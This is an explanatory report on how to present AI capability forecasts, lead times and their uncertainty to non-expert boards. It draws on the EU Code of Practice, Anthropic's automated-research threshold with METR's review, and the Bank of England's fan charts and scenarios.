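# Presenting AI capability forecasts and their uncertainty to non-expert directors

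## What directors need from a capability forecast

A capability forecast is a prediction of what future AI models will be able to do by a given date, or of when they will reach a given level. Companies that build the most advanced models, usually called frontier models, make these forecasts for commercial reasons and for safety. Some abilities, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, call for protections that take months to build, so a company that first discovers such an ability in a finished model will be late in building them. Researchers inside the company produce the forecast, but the board of directors is partly responsible for acting on it, and few directors are likely to have trained a model or designed a test for one.

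### What a board does and who sits on it

Managers run a company and the board oversees them. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, says in its principles of corporate governance that the board should guide strategy, review budgets and major spending, choose the chief executive and decide how much risk the company will accept. Directors also owe a duty of care, which requires them to act on a fully informed basis. The OECD takes this to mean that directors should satisfy themselves that the company's key information systems are fundamentally sound. On that reading, a director needs to understand a capability forecast well enough to judge whether the process behind it deserves trust, but need not be able to redo it.

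Most directors lack AI expertise, though estimates vary with the definition used. The Conference Board, a business research group, put disclosed AI expertise among directors of S&P 500 companies at 2.7% in 2025, compared with 51% for technology expertise in general. Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* (2026) uses a looser definition and puts the share at about a fifth of non-executive directors, who have no part in daily management. Morgan Stanley also finds at least one such director at 68% of S&P 500 companies, while Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) cites a figure of 13%.

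Recruitment explains much of this. Boards have to approve accounts, so they recruit people who can read them. Financial executives make up 34% of this year's first-time directors on S&P 500 boards, according to the search firm Spencer Stuart (2026).

These counts cover large American companies, and a frontier developer may well choose more technical directors. It may also deliberately choose people with broad backgrounds. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's board, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic has announced that one trustee is Ben Bernanke, the economist who chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014.

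Directors also have little time. In Corporate Board Member's *What Directors Think 2026* (2026), 58% of directors wanted fewer presentations and more time for strategic planning, and 53% said they do not often receive real-time data between meetings. A capability forecast will probably get a page and a few minutes, and directors may have to rely on that page until the next meeting.

### The decisions that turn on a forecast

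Boards have to fund safeguards early because they take time to build. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its public rulebook for catastrophic risks, includes ambitious research projects on security and a plan to log and analyse all critical AI development work inside the company. A board deciding whether to fund such work this quarter or next year wants to know when the safeguards will be needed.

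Approving a training run or a release is a decision about one particular model. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposed that companies state before training begins what capability level they expect and whether it will approach a risk threshold. The board does not always make the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer normally make it and then inform the board, but the board and the trust must approve the company's risk report when the case for going ahead rests largely on the danger that rivals' models pose anyway. At other companies, responsibility is often less clear. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the published policies of twelve developers and found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

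A board may also want a second opinion. Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a risk report covers models past a certain threshold and its public version omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important. If the board judges the omissions to be that important, that is enough to meet the second condition. The company asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, so directors who expect a model to cross the threshold have reason to find reviewers beforehand.

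### Two readings of one chart

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability that a company has said would require stronger safeguards. Lead time, which some developers now have a duty to estimate, is the time left before forecasters expect a model to cross that threshold. A board may see a forecast of the capability level, the lead time, or both in one chart.

A hypothetical chart shows months along the bottom and a test score up the side. On 1 January the best model scores 76, and the company has set its threshold at 100. The central line rises by 3 points a month. Around it is a shaded band whose lower edge rises by 2 points a month and whose upper edge rises by 4. On any given date, the forecasters see an 80% chance that the score is inside the band, a 10% chance that it is above and a 10% chance that it is below.

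To see how capable models are forecast to be on 1 June, a director reads up the chart from that date. The central line is at 91 and the band runs from 86 to 96, all below the threshold of 100. To see when models are forecast to cross the threshold, the director reads across the chart from 100. The upper edge of the band reaches that score on 1 July, the central line on 1 September and the lower edge on the following 1 January. The June forecast looks comfortable on its own, but there is a 10% chance of a crossing by 1 July, just a month later.

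The top of the band gives the early end of the lead time and the bottom gives the late end, because higher capability means an earlier date. As long as scores never fall, the chance that the threshold has been crossed by a given date equals the chance that the score on that date is 100 or more. In June the band extends 5 points either side of the line, but along the threshold it extends two months to the early side and four to the late side. The dates are lopsided because lead time is the number of points remaining divided by the points gained each month, so 24 points take six, eight or twelve months at 4, 3 or 2 points a month.

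A decision about one model's release needs the vertical reading, and a decision about when to start building safeguards needs the horizontal one. Real thresholds can make the two harder to separate. Anthropic's threshold for automated research counts as met if the company observes *or expects* AI progress at double its earlier pace, with automation as a plausible cause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be short of the threshold, while calling that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true. A director who looked only at the current model would have seen a company below the threshold and missed that the forecast gave a lead time of zero.

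### Which number is the central estimate?

Forecasters rarely hand over a whole set of possibilities. They put forward a central estimate, a single value that stands for the rest, and there is more than one way to choose it. Suppose that a team's analysis (a calculation of its own) comes down to eleven equally likely lead times, in months from 1 January 2027:

4, 6, 6, 6, 8, 9, 12, 15, 18, 24, 35

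| Term | Meaning | Lead time | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | the most frequent value | 6 months | July 2027 |
| Median | the middle value, with as many below as above | 9 months | October 2027 |
| Mean | the sum of the values divided by their number | 13 months | February 2028 |
| 10th percentile | the value with about 10% of the possibilities below it | 6 months | July 2027 |
| 90th percentile | the value with about 90% of the possibilities below it | 24 months | January 2029 |
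| 80% interval | the range between those two percentiles | 6 to 24 months | July 2027 to January 2029 |

A point forecast gives only a central estimate. An interval is a range with a stated probability of containing the outcome. Here the interval contains nine of the eleven values, which is as close to 80% as is possible with eleven values.

The mode, the median and the mean are all valid central estimates, but here the mean is more than twice the mode. Late possibilities cause the gap. If the final entry were 120 months instead of 35, the mean would rise to almost 21 months and the median would stay at 9. If the final entry were "never", the mean would be undefined. The median is therefore better suited to dates, but any of the three can mislead a board that does not know which one it has.

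Even a well-labelled central estimate may be the wrong number for the decision. Suppose a security upgrade takes nine months and would be ready exactly at the median date. In five of the eleven possibilities, the capability would arrive before the upgrade was ready. To be ready in ten of the eleven, the company would have to finish in six months. A board that is paying for safeguards should therefore care most about the early end of the interval.

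### Four sources of uncertainty

Forecasters may not know exactly where today's models stand. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The evaluation nonprofit METR later concluded, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. On the imaginary chart, measurement error shifts the line's starting point. If the true score on 1 January is 82 rather than 76, the central forecast crosses the threshold two months sooner.

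The rate of progress is also uncertain, and the band widens because an error in the rate grows with every month of the forecast. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Doubling the slope of the chart cuts the central lead time from eight months to four. The effect is more striking on multiplicative measures. Anthropic's policy gives the example of a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold, for a ninefold gain overall. At twice that rate, two such years of progress would fit into one, for an 81-fold gain.

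A trend can also break. The uncertainty band on a chart is usually calculated from past progress, on the assumption that whatever drove that progress will continue. More data makes the estimate of the past rate more precise but gives little warning that a new training method or a chip shortage is about to change the rate. Belfield adds that training runs can produce surprises that cannot be predicted from their inputs. METR's researchers attributed much of the speed-up at Anthropic to help from AI itself, and progress that speeds up further progress is unlikely to follow a straight line. Directors can reasonably ask whether the forecasters allowed for a break in the trend when they drew the band.

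The test may miss the danger altogether. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its productivity figures show how much a convenient measure can differ from what it is meant to track. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* says the company reported an eightfold rise in lines of code and called it almost certainly an overstatement of the real gain. The median answer in a survey of 130 employees was a fourfold boost to output, which Anthropic also thought was a bit high. An accurate forecast of lines of code could therefore still be wrong about research. This uncertainty does not fit naturally inside the band, because it concerns what the vertical axis measures and whether 100 was the right threshold, so someone has to describe it in words beside the chart.

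### False precision, anchoring and numeracy

False precision means stating a figure more exactly than the evidence allows. For example, a board paper might give the crossing date as 14 September when the analysis supports only "some time between July and January".

Anchoring is the tendency for later judgements to stay close to a first or prominent number. A board that heard "nine months" in March may think a revised estimate of four months in April is exaggerated and plan for seven.

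Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers. In capability forecasts, these are mainly probabilities and growth rates. A director who hears that a capability doubles every four months may plan for it to triple in a year, but three doublings would multiply it by eight.

The obvious ways to present uncertainty each solve one problem and create another. A range is more honest than a single date, but readers need more numeracy to interpret it. Leaving out the central estimate removes one anchor, but directors may then work out a midpoint themselves or choose whichever end of the range suits their existing plan. Rounding "14 September" to "the autumn" removes the false precision, but leaves the finance committee with no date by which the safeguards must be paid for.

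## What AI companies must estimate and what their boards are told

In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a guide to complying with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models. Developers that sign up to it promise to write a framework for managing severe risks, which must include forecasts of their lead times.

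### The timeline estimate in the EU Code

The chapter requires "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" in a higher risk tier than any of their models has reached. Tiers must be defined by capabilities, be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Each estimate therefore gives the time until one of the signatory's models, released or not, crosses a capability threshold. The chapter requires tiers for four risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks and mass manipulation), so a signatory must provide at least four estimates.

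An estimate may be a range or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other developers. Because the wording is "may", a single date would also be acceptable. Only the justification is required, and it must include the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate.

Under that wording, a team can report a range without giving a probability. "Reasonably foresee" could refer to the earliest date worth worrying about, or to the date by which a crossing is more likely than not. The team with eleven equally likely lead times could defend reporting "6 months", "9 months" or "6 to 24 months", so a director would have to ask which kind of number it was.

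Other provisions keep the forecasts current. Signatories promise their best efforts to collect information relevant to the estimates after a model's release. They reassess the framework at least once a year from then on, taking account of how they expect to develop and use models over the next twelve months. When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that allows for later improvements in capability and for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A board could likewise ask how far off the last few forecasts were and in which direction.

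Companies choose whether to sign the Code, but the AI Act binds them either way. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four legal duties that the chapter mainly addresses: evaluating models, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping models secure. Forecasting is not one of them, so a developer that proves compliance without the Code might never write a timeline. Departing from the Code is not in itself an offence, but from 2 August 2026 the Act, as passed in 2024, lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models that break its rules up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever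 is higher.

The estimates go to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, which receives each framework unredacted within five business days of its approval. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and companies can remove sensitive commercial information from it. Many timeline estimates may therefore have been read by no one outside the companies and the AI Office. METR (2025) has published a template framework that companies can use as a model, with a section called "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

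### What the Code asks of a board

The Code's term for a board is a "management body", which has an executive function (running the company) and a supervisory function (checking the people who run it). Non-specialist directors mostly do the second job. The Code presumes that a company has allocated responsibility properly if it makes four assignments:

- A committee of supervisory directors, or an independent council, oversees how the company manages the risks.
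- Executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates.
- Another executive, who runs neither, monitors those risks.
- Someone such as the head of internal audit assures the supervisory side that the process is adequate.

Directors also oversee whether these people have enough staff, money, computing power and access to information.

None of this requires anyone to show directors the timeline estimates. The framework that contains them needs whatever approvals the company's own procedures require, which may or may not include the board's. Under the Code, directors do receive assurance about the process. That fits the OECD's reading of the duty of care, but a director could receive a clean audit of the forecasting process and still not know whether the next tier was four months or four years away.

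Boards may also receive risk ratings only as words. Under the Code, a company can estimate a risk with a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", with one word for probability and another for impact, or with a percentage range for probability and a range of damage in euros. Directors can compare only the last of these with the cost of a safeguard.

### What three companies publish

Whether a board hears about an approaching threshold depends on the company's own rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the rules in force in 2025. At Anthropic, decisions went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the company proceeded. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group advised on whether safeguards were good enough for deployment, company leaders accepted or rejected the advice, and a board committee oversaw the result.

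Google DeepMind's version relied on alert thresholds. When a model reached one, staff drew up a response plan for approval by "appropriate corporate governance bodies". The examples given are internal councils at Google DeepMind and Google, not the board of Alphabet, the parent company. An alert also marks only a level that a model has already reached, and does not forecast when the next one will be reached.

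*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, identifies only one AI company with an official timeline for human-level AI, Anthropic. In March 2025 the company told the White House science office: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027." It defined powerful AI partly as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.

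That sentence is clearer than most because it includes a definition and a window of perhaps six months. But it gives no probability, so a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic thought 2028 was very unlikely or only slightly less likely than early 2027. The reader also cannot tell from the date when any particular safeguard has to be ready, because Nobel-level ability is not a tier in a risk framework. Redwood Research, which was sceptical of the prediction, had to work out for itself what would count as it coming true.

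Anthropic's risk reports mostly describe risk in words. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes a 186-page report that rated no threat higher than "low". The rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low". Automated research was also rated "low", but in the blogger's reading Anthropic was noticeably less confident about this than before, partly because models had come close to the maximum score on the best tests. A director who tracked only the ratings would have missed that change. Mowshowitz similarly complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that at several points in the report Anthropic concedes an objection but leaves its conclusion unchanged.

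Numbers in such reports need as much care as words. The February 2026 report drew on a survey of how staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR had also found in its own research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. A board paper that repeated the survey's headline figure without those doubts would be falsely precise, even if it copied the figure correctly.

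Board papers are private, so public frameworks and risk reports show only part of what directors see, and perhaps a small part. The companies do have internal forecasts. For example, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR passage that lists forecasts of a future model's metrics among the data Anthropic gave METR access to. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's directors saw the same forecasts, or in what form.

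### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

An outside evaluator read both the public and private versions of an Anthropic report, which makes the events of autumn 2026 unusually easy to examine. In the public version, dated 14 August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up of research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explains that the comparison was with how fast the work would go without AI.

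The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

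"Not yet by a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, but it would be equally true of 1.2, which would mean something very different to a board deciding when to pay for safeguards. Suppose that 1.97 were the central estimate and that errors were normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.3. There would then be about a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but hardly enough to make a flat "not yet" an adequate summary. When an estimate is this close to a threshold, directors learn little from being told only which side it falls on.

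In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, and a board needs both. The first helps it decide whether to keep using the models, and the second helps it decide how soon to prepare for the next ones.

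### How fast was twice as fast?

METR published its own estimate on the same day, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They judged it likely that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They called the uncertainty high and said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

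The estimate came with several other ranges that are easy to confuse. Much of the public case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The speed-up on that index was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the interval holds only if the chosen method of analysis is right. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not extend to messier work. A board should first see METR's overall judgement, a range of 1.3 to 3, although METR gave no probability for it.

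The range matters more when it is converted into lead time. On the hypothetical chart with a central lead time of eight months, a speed-up of 1.3 leaves just over six months, a speed-up of 2 leaves four, and a speed-up of 3 leaves less than three. A safeguard that takes five months to build would be ready in time in the first case and late in the other two. AP (2026) summarized the finding in one line as "around twice as quickly", which is fair for a newspaper, but a director who had only that line would plan for four months.

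The estimate also depends on which models are included in the data. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could still support a case for a single jump with no lasting change of pace. In his view, Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. They also helped raise the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier company document. Directors are entitled to information that the public never gets, so a chart made for them should include the unreleased models and label them as unreleased.

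METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. It also says that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Readers outside the company therefore cannot fully check whether METR's confidence is justified, but Anthropic's directors can ask management for the redacted evidence.

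### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and called that guess substantially uncertain too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. He argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and part of the acceleration should be credited to that extra power. In his formula, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45, so doubling labour alone raises progress by about 46%, while doubling both doubles it. He adds that his result does not depend on this exact formula.

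METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not explain the acceleration, but that finding does not settle Tadepalli's point, which is about the computing power used for experiments. The answer matters to directors because they have a say in how much computing power the company buys. If experiments account for more than half of the speed-up, the pace depends heavily on those purchases. If AI is doing nearly all of it, a smaller chip budget would probably slow progress less.

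Directors may also hear far larger numbers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reasons backwards from the doubling in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Researchers' labour is only one input to better algorithms, so it would need a boost of perhaps four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, which brings the figure to roughly ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelve. An engineer's "twelve times" and an evaluator's "twice" measure different things, the boost to researchers' labour and the overall pace of progress, but a director who heard both might conclude that one was wrong.

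### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic changed its wording to investors within days. Early in November it said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. On 6 November Cotra compared METR's findings with the company's policy and concluded that the threshold already looked crossed. Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, based on expected progress.

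"May imminently meet" doesn't specify a probability or a date. "Expect" could mean a probability of 55% or 95%, and the threshold counts as met either way. A director hearing the declaration would have learned that the stronger protections were due, but much less about how large a speed-up the company expected from the models, or how soon.

A few weeks earlier, by contrast, Google DeepMind had said it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. "No significant speed-up" can mean that the company looked closely and found almost none, or that its index was too noisy to show a modest one. If the index is about as noisy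 as the one METR used at Anthropic, a true speed-up of 1.3 times could easily go unnoticed.

| Statement | What it compares | Size | Likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August, public | Research speed with and without AI | Below 2 times | None given | A flat "not yet" |
| Anthropic, August, private | The same | Just below 2 times | Above 2 is "plausible" | Estimate more likely too high than too low |
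| Google DeepMind, October | Its capability index now and in the past | No significant change | None given | Unclear |
| METR, November | Progress on well-specified tasks, now and before October 2025 | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise | "Likely", with no percentage | High uncertainty, stated openly |
| Anthropic, 10 November | Expected progress and the fastest steady pace before AI helped much | At least 2 times | "Expect", with no percentage | Rests on forecasts of future models |

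The number two appears in four of the five rows, but with three different baselines. Anthropic's August figure measures how quickly people get research done, while METR's measures how quickly the models improve, and the first can rise a lot before the second rises much. METR and Google DeepMind don't contradict each other either, because they were describing different companies. A director who sits on one company's board and reads about the other in the news should ask what the speed-up is measured against before asking how large it is.

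## The Bank of England's fan chart and its turn to scenarios

The Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts since 1993 and has shown their uncertainty in several ways. Its nine-member Monetary Policy Committee sets the UK's main interest rate and aims for inflation of 2%. A change in interest rates affects inflation mostly over the following year or two, so the committee has to act on a forecast, as a board does when it funds safeguards before a model needs them. The Bank's best-known format is the fan chart, a line chart that surrounds the forecast with shaded intervals, which usually widen with time. In April 2026 the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast, but it had brought the central forecast back by July.

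### When the fan chart began

Sources give three different years for the first fan chart. Bernanke's *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), a review that the Bank commissioned, dates it to 1992, the year the UK adopted its inflation target. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, gives 1993 in *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026). The chart that the Bank of England printed from that year was an earlier design, with a central line inside a single blue band. The most reliable source is *The Inflation Report projections* (1998), by Britton, Fisher and Whitley, three members of the Bank's forecasting staff, which dates the first fan chart to February 1996.

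The edges of the blue band lay one average forecast error above and below the line. If errors follow a bell curve, a band of that width contains about 57% of outcomes, but many readers took its edges for the highest and lowest possible values. They also paid too much attention to small changes in the line. The Bank's staff and governors spent at least as much time discussing how the line might be wrong as fine-tuning it, but the chart showed none of that discussion.

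### How the Bank builds a fan

Three numbers determine the fan at each date. The first is the mode, the most likely rate of inflation. Staff calculate it by running the committee's agreed assumptions about the economy through a model.

The second number is the fan's width. Staff start from the Bank's past forecast errors, which in 1998 covered the previous ten years, and the committee then widens or narrows the fan if it thinks the future is more or less uncertain than the past. Britton and colleagues warn that forecasters are always tempted to think the present unusually uncertain.

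The third is the skew, which shows whether the risks are greater on one side of the central forecast. In 1997 several building societies, which are customer-owned lenders, became banks and gave their members windfalls. The Bank assumed that people would spend only a small part of the money in the first year, but thought spending was much more likely to be above that assumption than below it. To quantify such a risk, staff rerun the model with the higher spending and the committee chooses a probability for it. Suppose the higher spending would add 1 percentage point to inflation and the committee gives it a 40% chance. The mean forecast then rises by 0.4 points, while the mode does not change. The Bank used this gap between the mean and the mode to measure the balance of risks.

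A two-piece normal distribution combines the three numbers. It consists of the left half of one bell curve and the right half of another, scaled so that they meet at the peak. The Bank's staff wrote it with one spread and a skew parameter, but an equivalent form with two spreads is easier to follow:

f(x) = A × exp(−(x − m)² / 2s²), where A = 2 / ((s₁ + s₂) × √(2π))

Here m is the mode, and s equals s₁ below the mode and s₂ above it. The factor A makes the total probability equal one. The area of each half is proportional to its spread, so the probability above the mode is s₂ / (s₁ + s₂). The mean exceeds the mode by about 0.8 × (s₂ − s₁). Suppose that the mode is 2%, with a spread of 1.0 below and 1.5 above:

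| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Mode, where the Bank draws its line | 2.0% |
| Median | about 2.3% |
| Mean | 2.4% |
| Probability that inflation is above the line | 60% |
| 80% interval drawn by the Bank's method | 0.7% to 3.9% |
| 80% interval with a 10% chance on each side | 0.8% to 4.1% |

The two intervals differ because of how the Bank shades its chart. Staff draw the darkest band by picking two points with equal probability density, one on each side of the mode, and moving them outwards together until they enclose 10% of the distribution. They add pairs of lighter bands in the same way until the fan covers 90%, leaving the other 10% in the white space outside. In the example, an 80% interval drawn this way leaves an 8% chance below it and a 12% chance above. The darkest band runs from about 1.9% to 2.2% and contains neither the median nor the mean.

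Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, objected to both choices. He proposed intervals with an equal chance of inflation falling above or below them, and pointed out that the mode understates average inflation when the risks lean upwards. In his view, the Bank's choices implied an "all-or-nothing" attitude to error, in which a forecaster cares whether the forecast is wrong but not by how much. Few boards would take that attitude to a late safeguard, because a year's delay matters more than a week's.

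The same choice would matter on a capability chart. If the forecasters drew the mode as their central line and used the spreads in the example, there would already be a 60% chance that a model had crossed the threshold by the day the line reached it. A director who assumed the chance was only 50% on that day would be planning too late.

Building the fan chart also changed how the committee worked. Members met the staff three times before each report, first to discuss assumptions and risks and then to revise drafts. Britton and colleagues thought this process made the committee look for where its central view was most likely to be wrong, and left a record of each judgement for later checking. Directors who see only the finished chart don't get these benefits.

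### Bernanke's case against the fan

In July 2023 the Bank's governing body asked Bernanke, now an Anthropic trustee, to review its forecasting. Inflation had just surprised almost every central bank, and he found that the Bank had done about as badly as the others. He and his team held about 60 interviews, and he sat in on the committee's meetings for its November 2023 decision. His report, published in April 2024, recommended dropping the fan charts.

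His main objection was to the committee's use of judgement in the fan charts. He thought past forecast errors were a defensible starting point, even though they take no account of later changes in the economy or in forecasting methods. But the committee's adjustments to the width and skew had "little or no explicit grounding in data or quantitative analysis", so the finished chart looked more precise than it was. The committee also adjusted the fans for inflation, growth and unemployment without systematically making them consistent with each other. A wider range for inflation should usually mean a different range for unemployment, and working out how different would take hundreds of simulations.

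He also found that few people looked at the charts. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed thought they were of little use for communication, and news reports rarely printed them. He wanted to replace them with a regular section on uncertainty that would give the Bank's record of forecast errors, explain recent ones, discuss the risks in words and perhaps include some scenarios. He also wanted to drop the published mean, because it depends on the same doubtful skew.

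The lack of attention to the charts matters less for a board, since somebody will walk the directors through the page. Bernanke also asked people whether the charts were useful but did not test whether they could read them. The complaint about judgement is more serious, because a capability forecast will probably involve even more judgement than an inflation forecast. Switching to words doesn't remove that judgement. A committee that calls the risks "tilted to the upside" is making the same kind of guess as one that draws a skew, but without giving a size that anyone can check later.

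Two of his other criticisms were about the forecasting process. Staff built each forecast by making small changes to the last one, and he feared this could hide changes in how the economy worked. This is anchoring by the forecasters themselves, which a better chart would not fix. He also wanted staff to point out large errors and meet the committee routinely to discuss whether those errors called for a different approach.

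The published forecast also sometimes differed from what the committee expected to happen. It assumed that interest rates would follow the path implied by market prices and that the government would do only what it had announced. In February 2021 the Bank projected high unemployment because it assumed that a pandemic wage-support scheme was about to end, although most people expected the government to extend it. A capability forecast that assumes a certain computing budget could mislead a board in the same way if nobody mentions the assumption.

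The Bank of England (2024) replied on the day the review came out. It promised to act on all twelve recommendations and agreed that fan charts had not been an effective way to tell the public about risks. It said careful thought was needed about whether scenarios were a sufficient substitute, and it did not promise to replace fan charts with them.

### Three scenarios and no central forecast

In February 2026 the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) still had a central projection, with scenarios beside it. Then war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices. Reuters (2026) reported that the uncertainty had led the Bank to move away from a single forecast, and the April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) contained three scenarios:

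| Scenario | Energy prices | Knock-on effects on wages and other prices | Peak inflation | Inflation after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Follow market futures prices, while households cut spending by more than usual | None | A little over 3½%, at the end of 2026 | A little below 2% |
| B | Peak at a similar level but fall more slowly | Modest | A little over 3½%, at the end of 2026 | Close to 2% |
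| C | Rise sharply and stay high | Much stronger | Over 6%, at the start of 2027 | About 2½% |

The only recent precedent was in May 2020, when a single pandemic scenario replaced the projection and its fan. That scenario was the committee's best guess, but none of the three in April 2026 was, according to committee member Alan Taylor's speech *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026). The Bank showed what would follow from each set of assumptions but did not tell readers which to plan for.

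The July *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) brought back the central projection, stated that the risks to inflation around it were tilted to the upside, and also included scenarios. The latest report, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November, has two scenarios alongside a central projection that the committee judges a reasonable baseline. In one scenario, energy prices rise sharply again and feed through to wages. In the other, demand is weaker and there are no knock-on effects.

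By then the outlook had changed a lot. Inflation reached 3.5% in September, 0.4 points above the July projection, and the Bank expected it to rise to around 5% by the middle of 2027. That is well above the peak in Scenarios A and B but below the peak in Scenario C, so the scenarios did bracket the new projection, which is a point in their favour. But anyone who had treated Scenario B as the forecast because it was in the middle would have planned for a peak of a little over 3½%.

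### Taylor's defence of the central forecast

Taylor gave his speech in June, between the April and July reports. He argued that staff cannot design an adverse scenario without a central forecast to compare it with, so the central forecast exists whether or not the Bank publishes it, and a mistake in it spreads to every scenario. He made the same argument about uncertainty: "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there." He said that omitting the chart could give a misleading impression of precision, and that even ordinary errors would then damage the Bank's credibility.

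Taylor then showed the baseline that April's readers had not been given. "Scenario T", for traditional, combined market energy prices with the usual judgement about knock-on effects, and it fell between A and B. He considered A, B and T all reasonably central. For Scenario C, however, staff had set energy prices at roughly the 95th percentile of what options markets implied. The published set therefore contained two fairly ordinary outcomes and one extreme one. A director shown three scenarios with no probabilities might give each a one-third chance, and would then greatly overestimate the chance of the extreme case.

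Taylor also passed on a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former member of the committee, that an odd number of scenarios can lead people to assume, wrongly, that the middle one is central. He suggested varying the number and giving guidance on probabilities. An even number of scenarios has no obvious middle, but readers can still average them, so giving probabilities is probably more useful than varying the number.

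Readers of the April scenarios also couldn't tell how much the energy shock and the knock-on effects each contributed, because both got stronger from A to C. Taylor added the missing combinations, pairing each of three energy paths with each of three strengths of knock-on effect, for nine in all. The energy shock accounted for most of the differences in the first year, and the knock-on effects showed up mainly in the second and third. A board could have the same trouble with "slow", "medium" and "fast" scenarios for AI progress if the fast one assumes both more chips and more help from AI in research.

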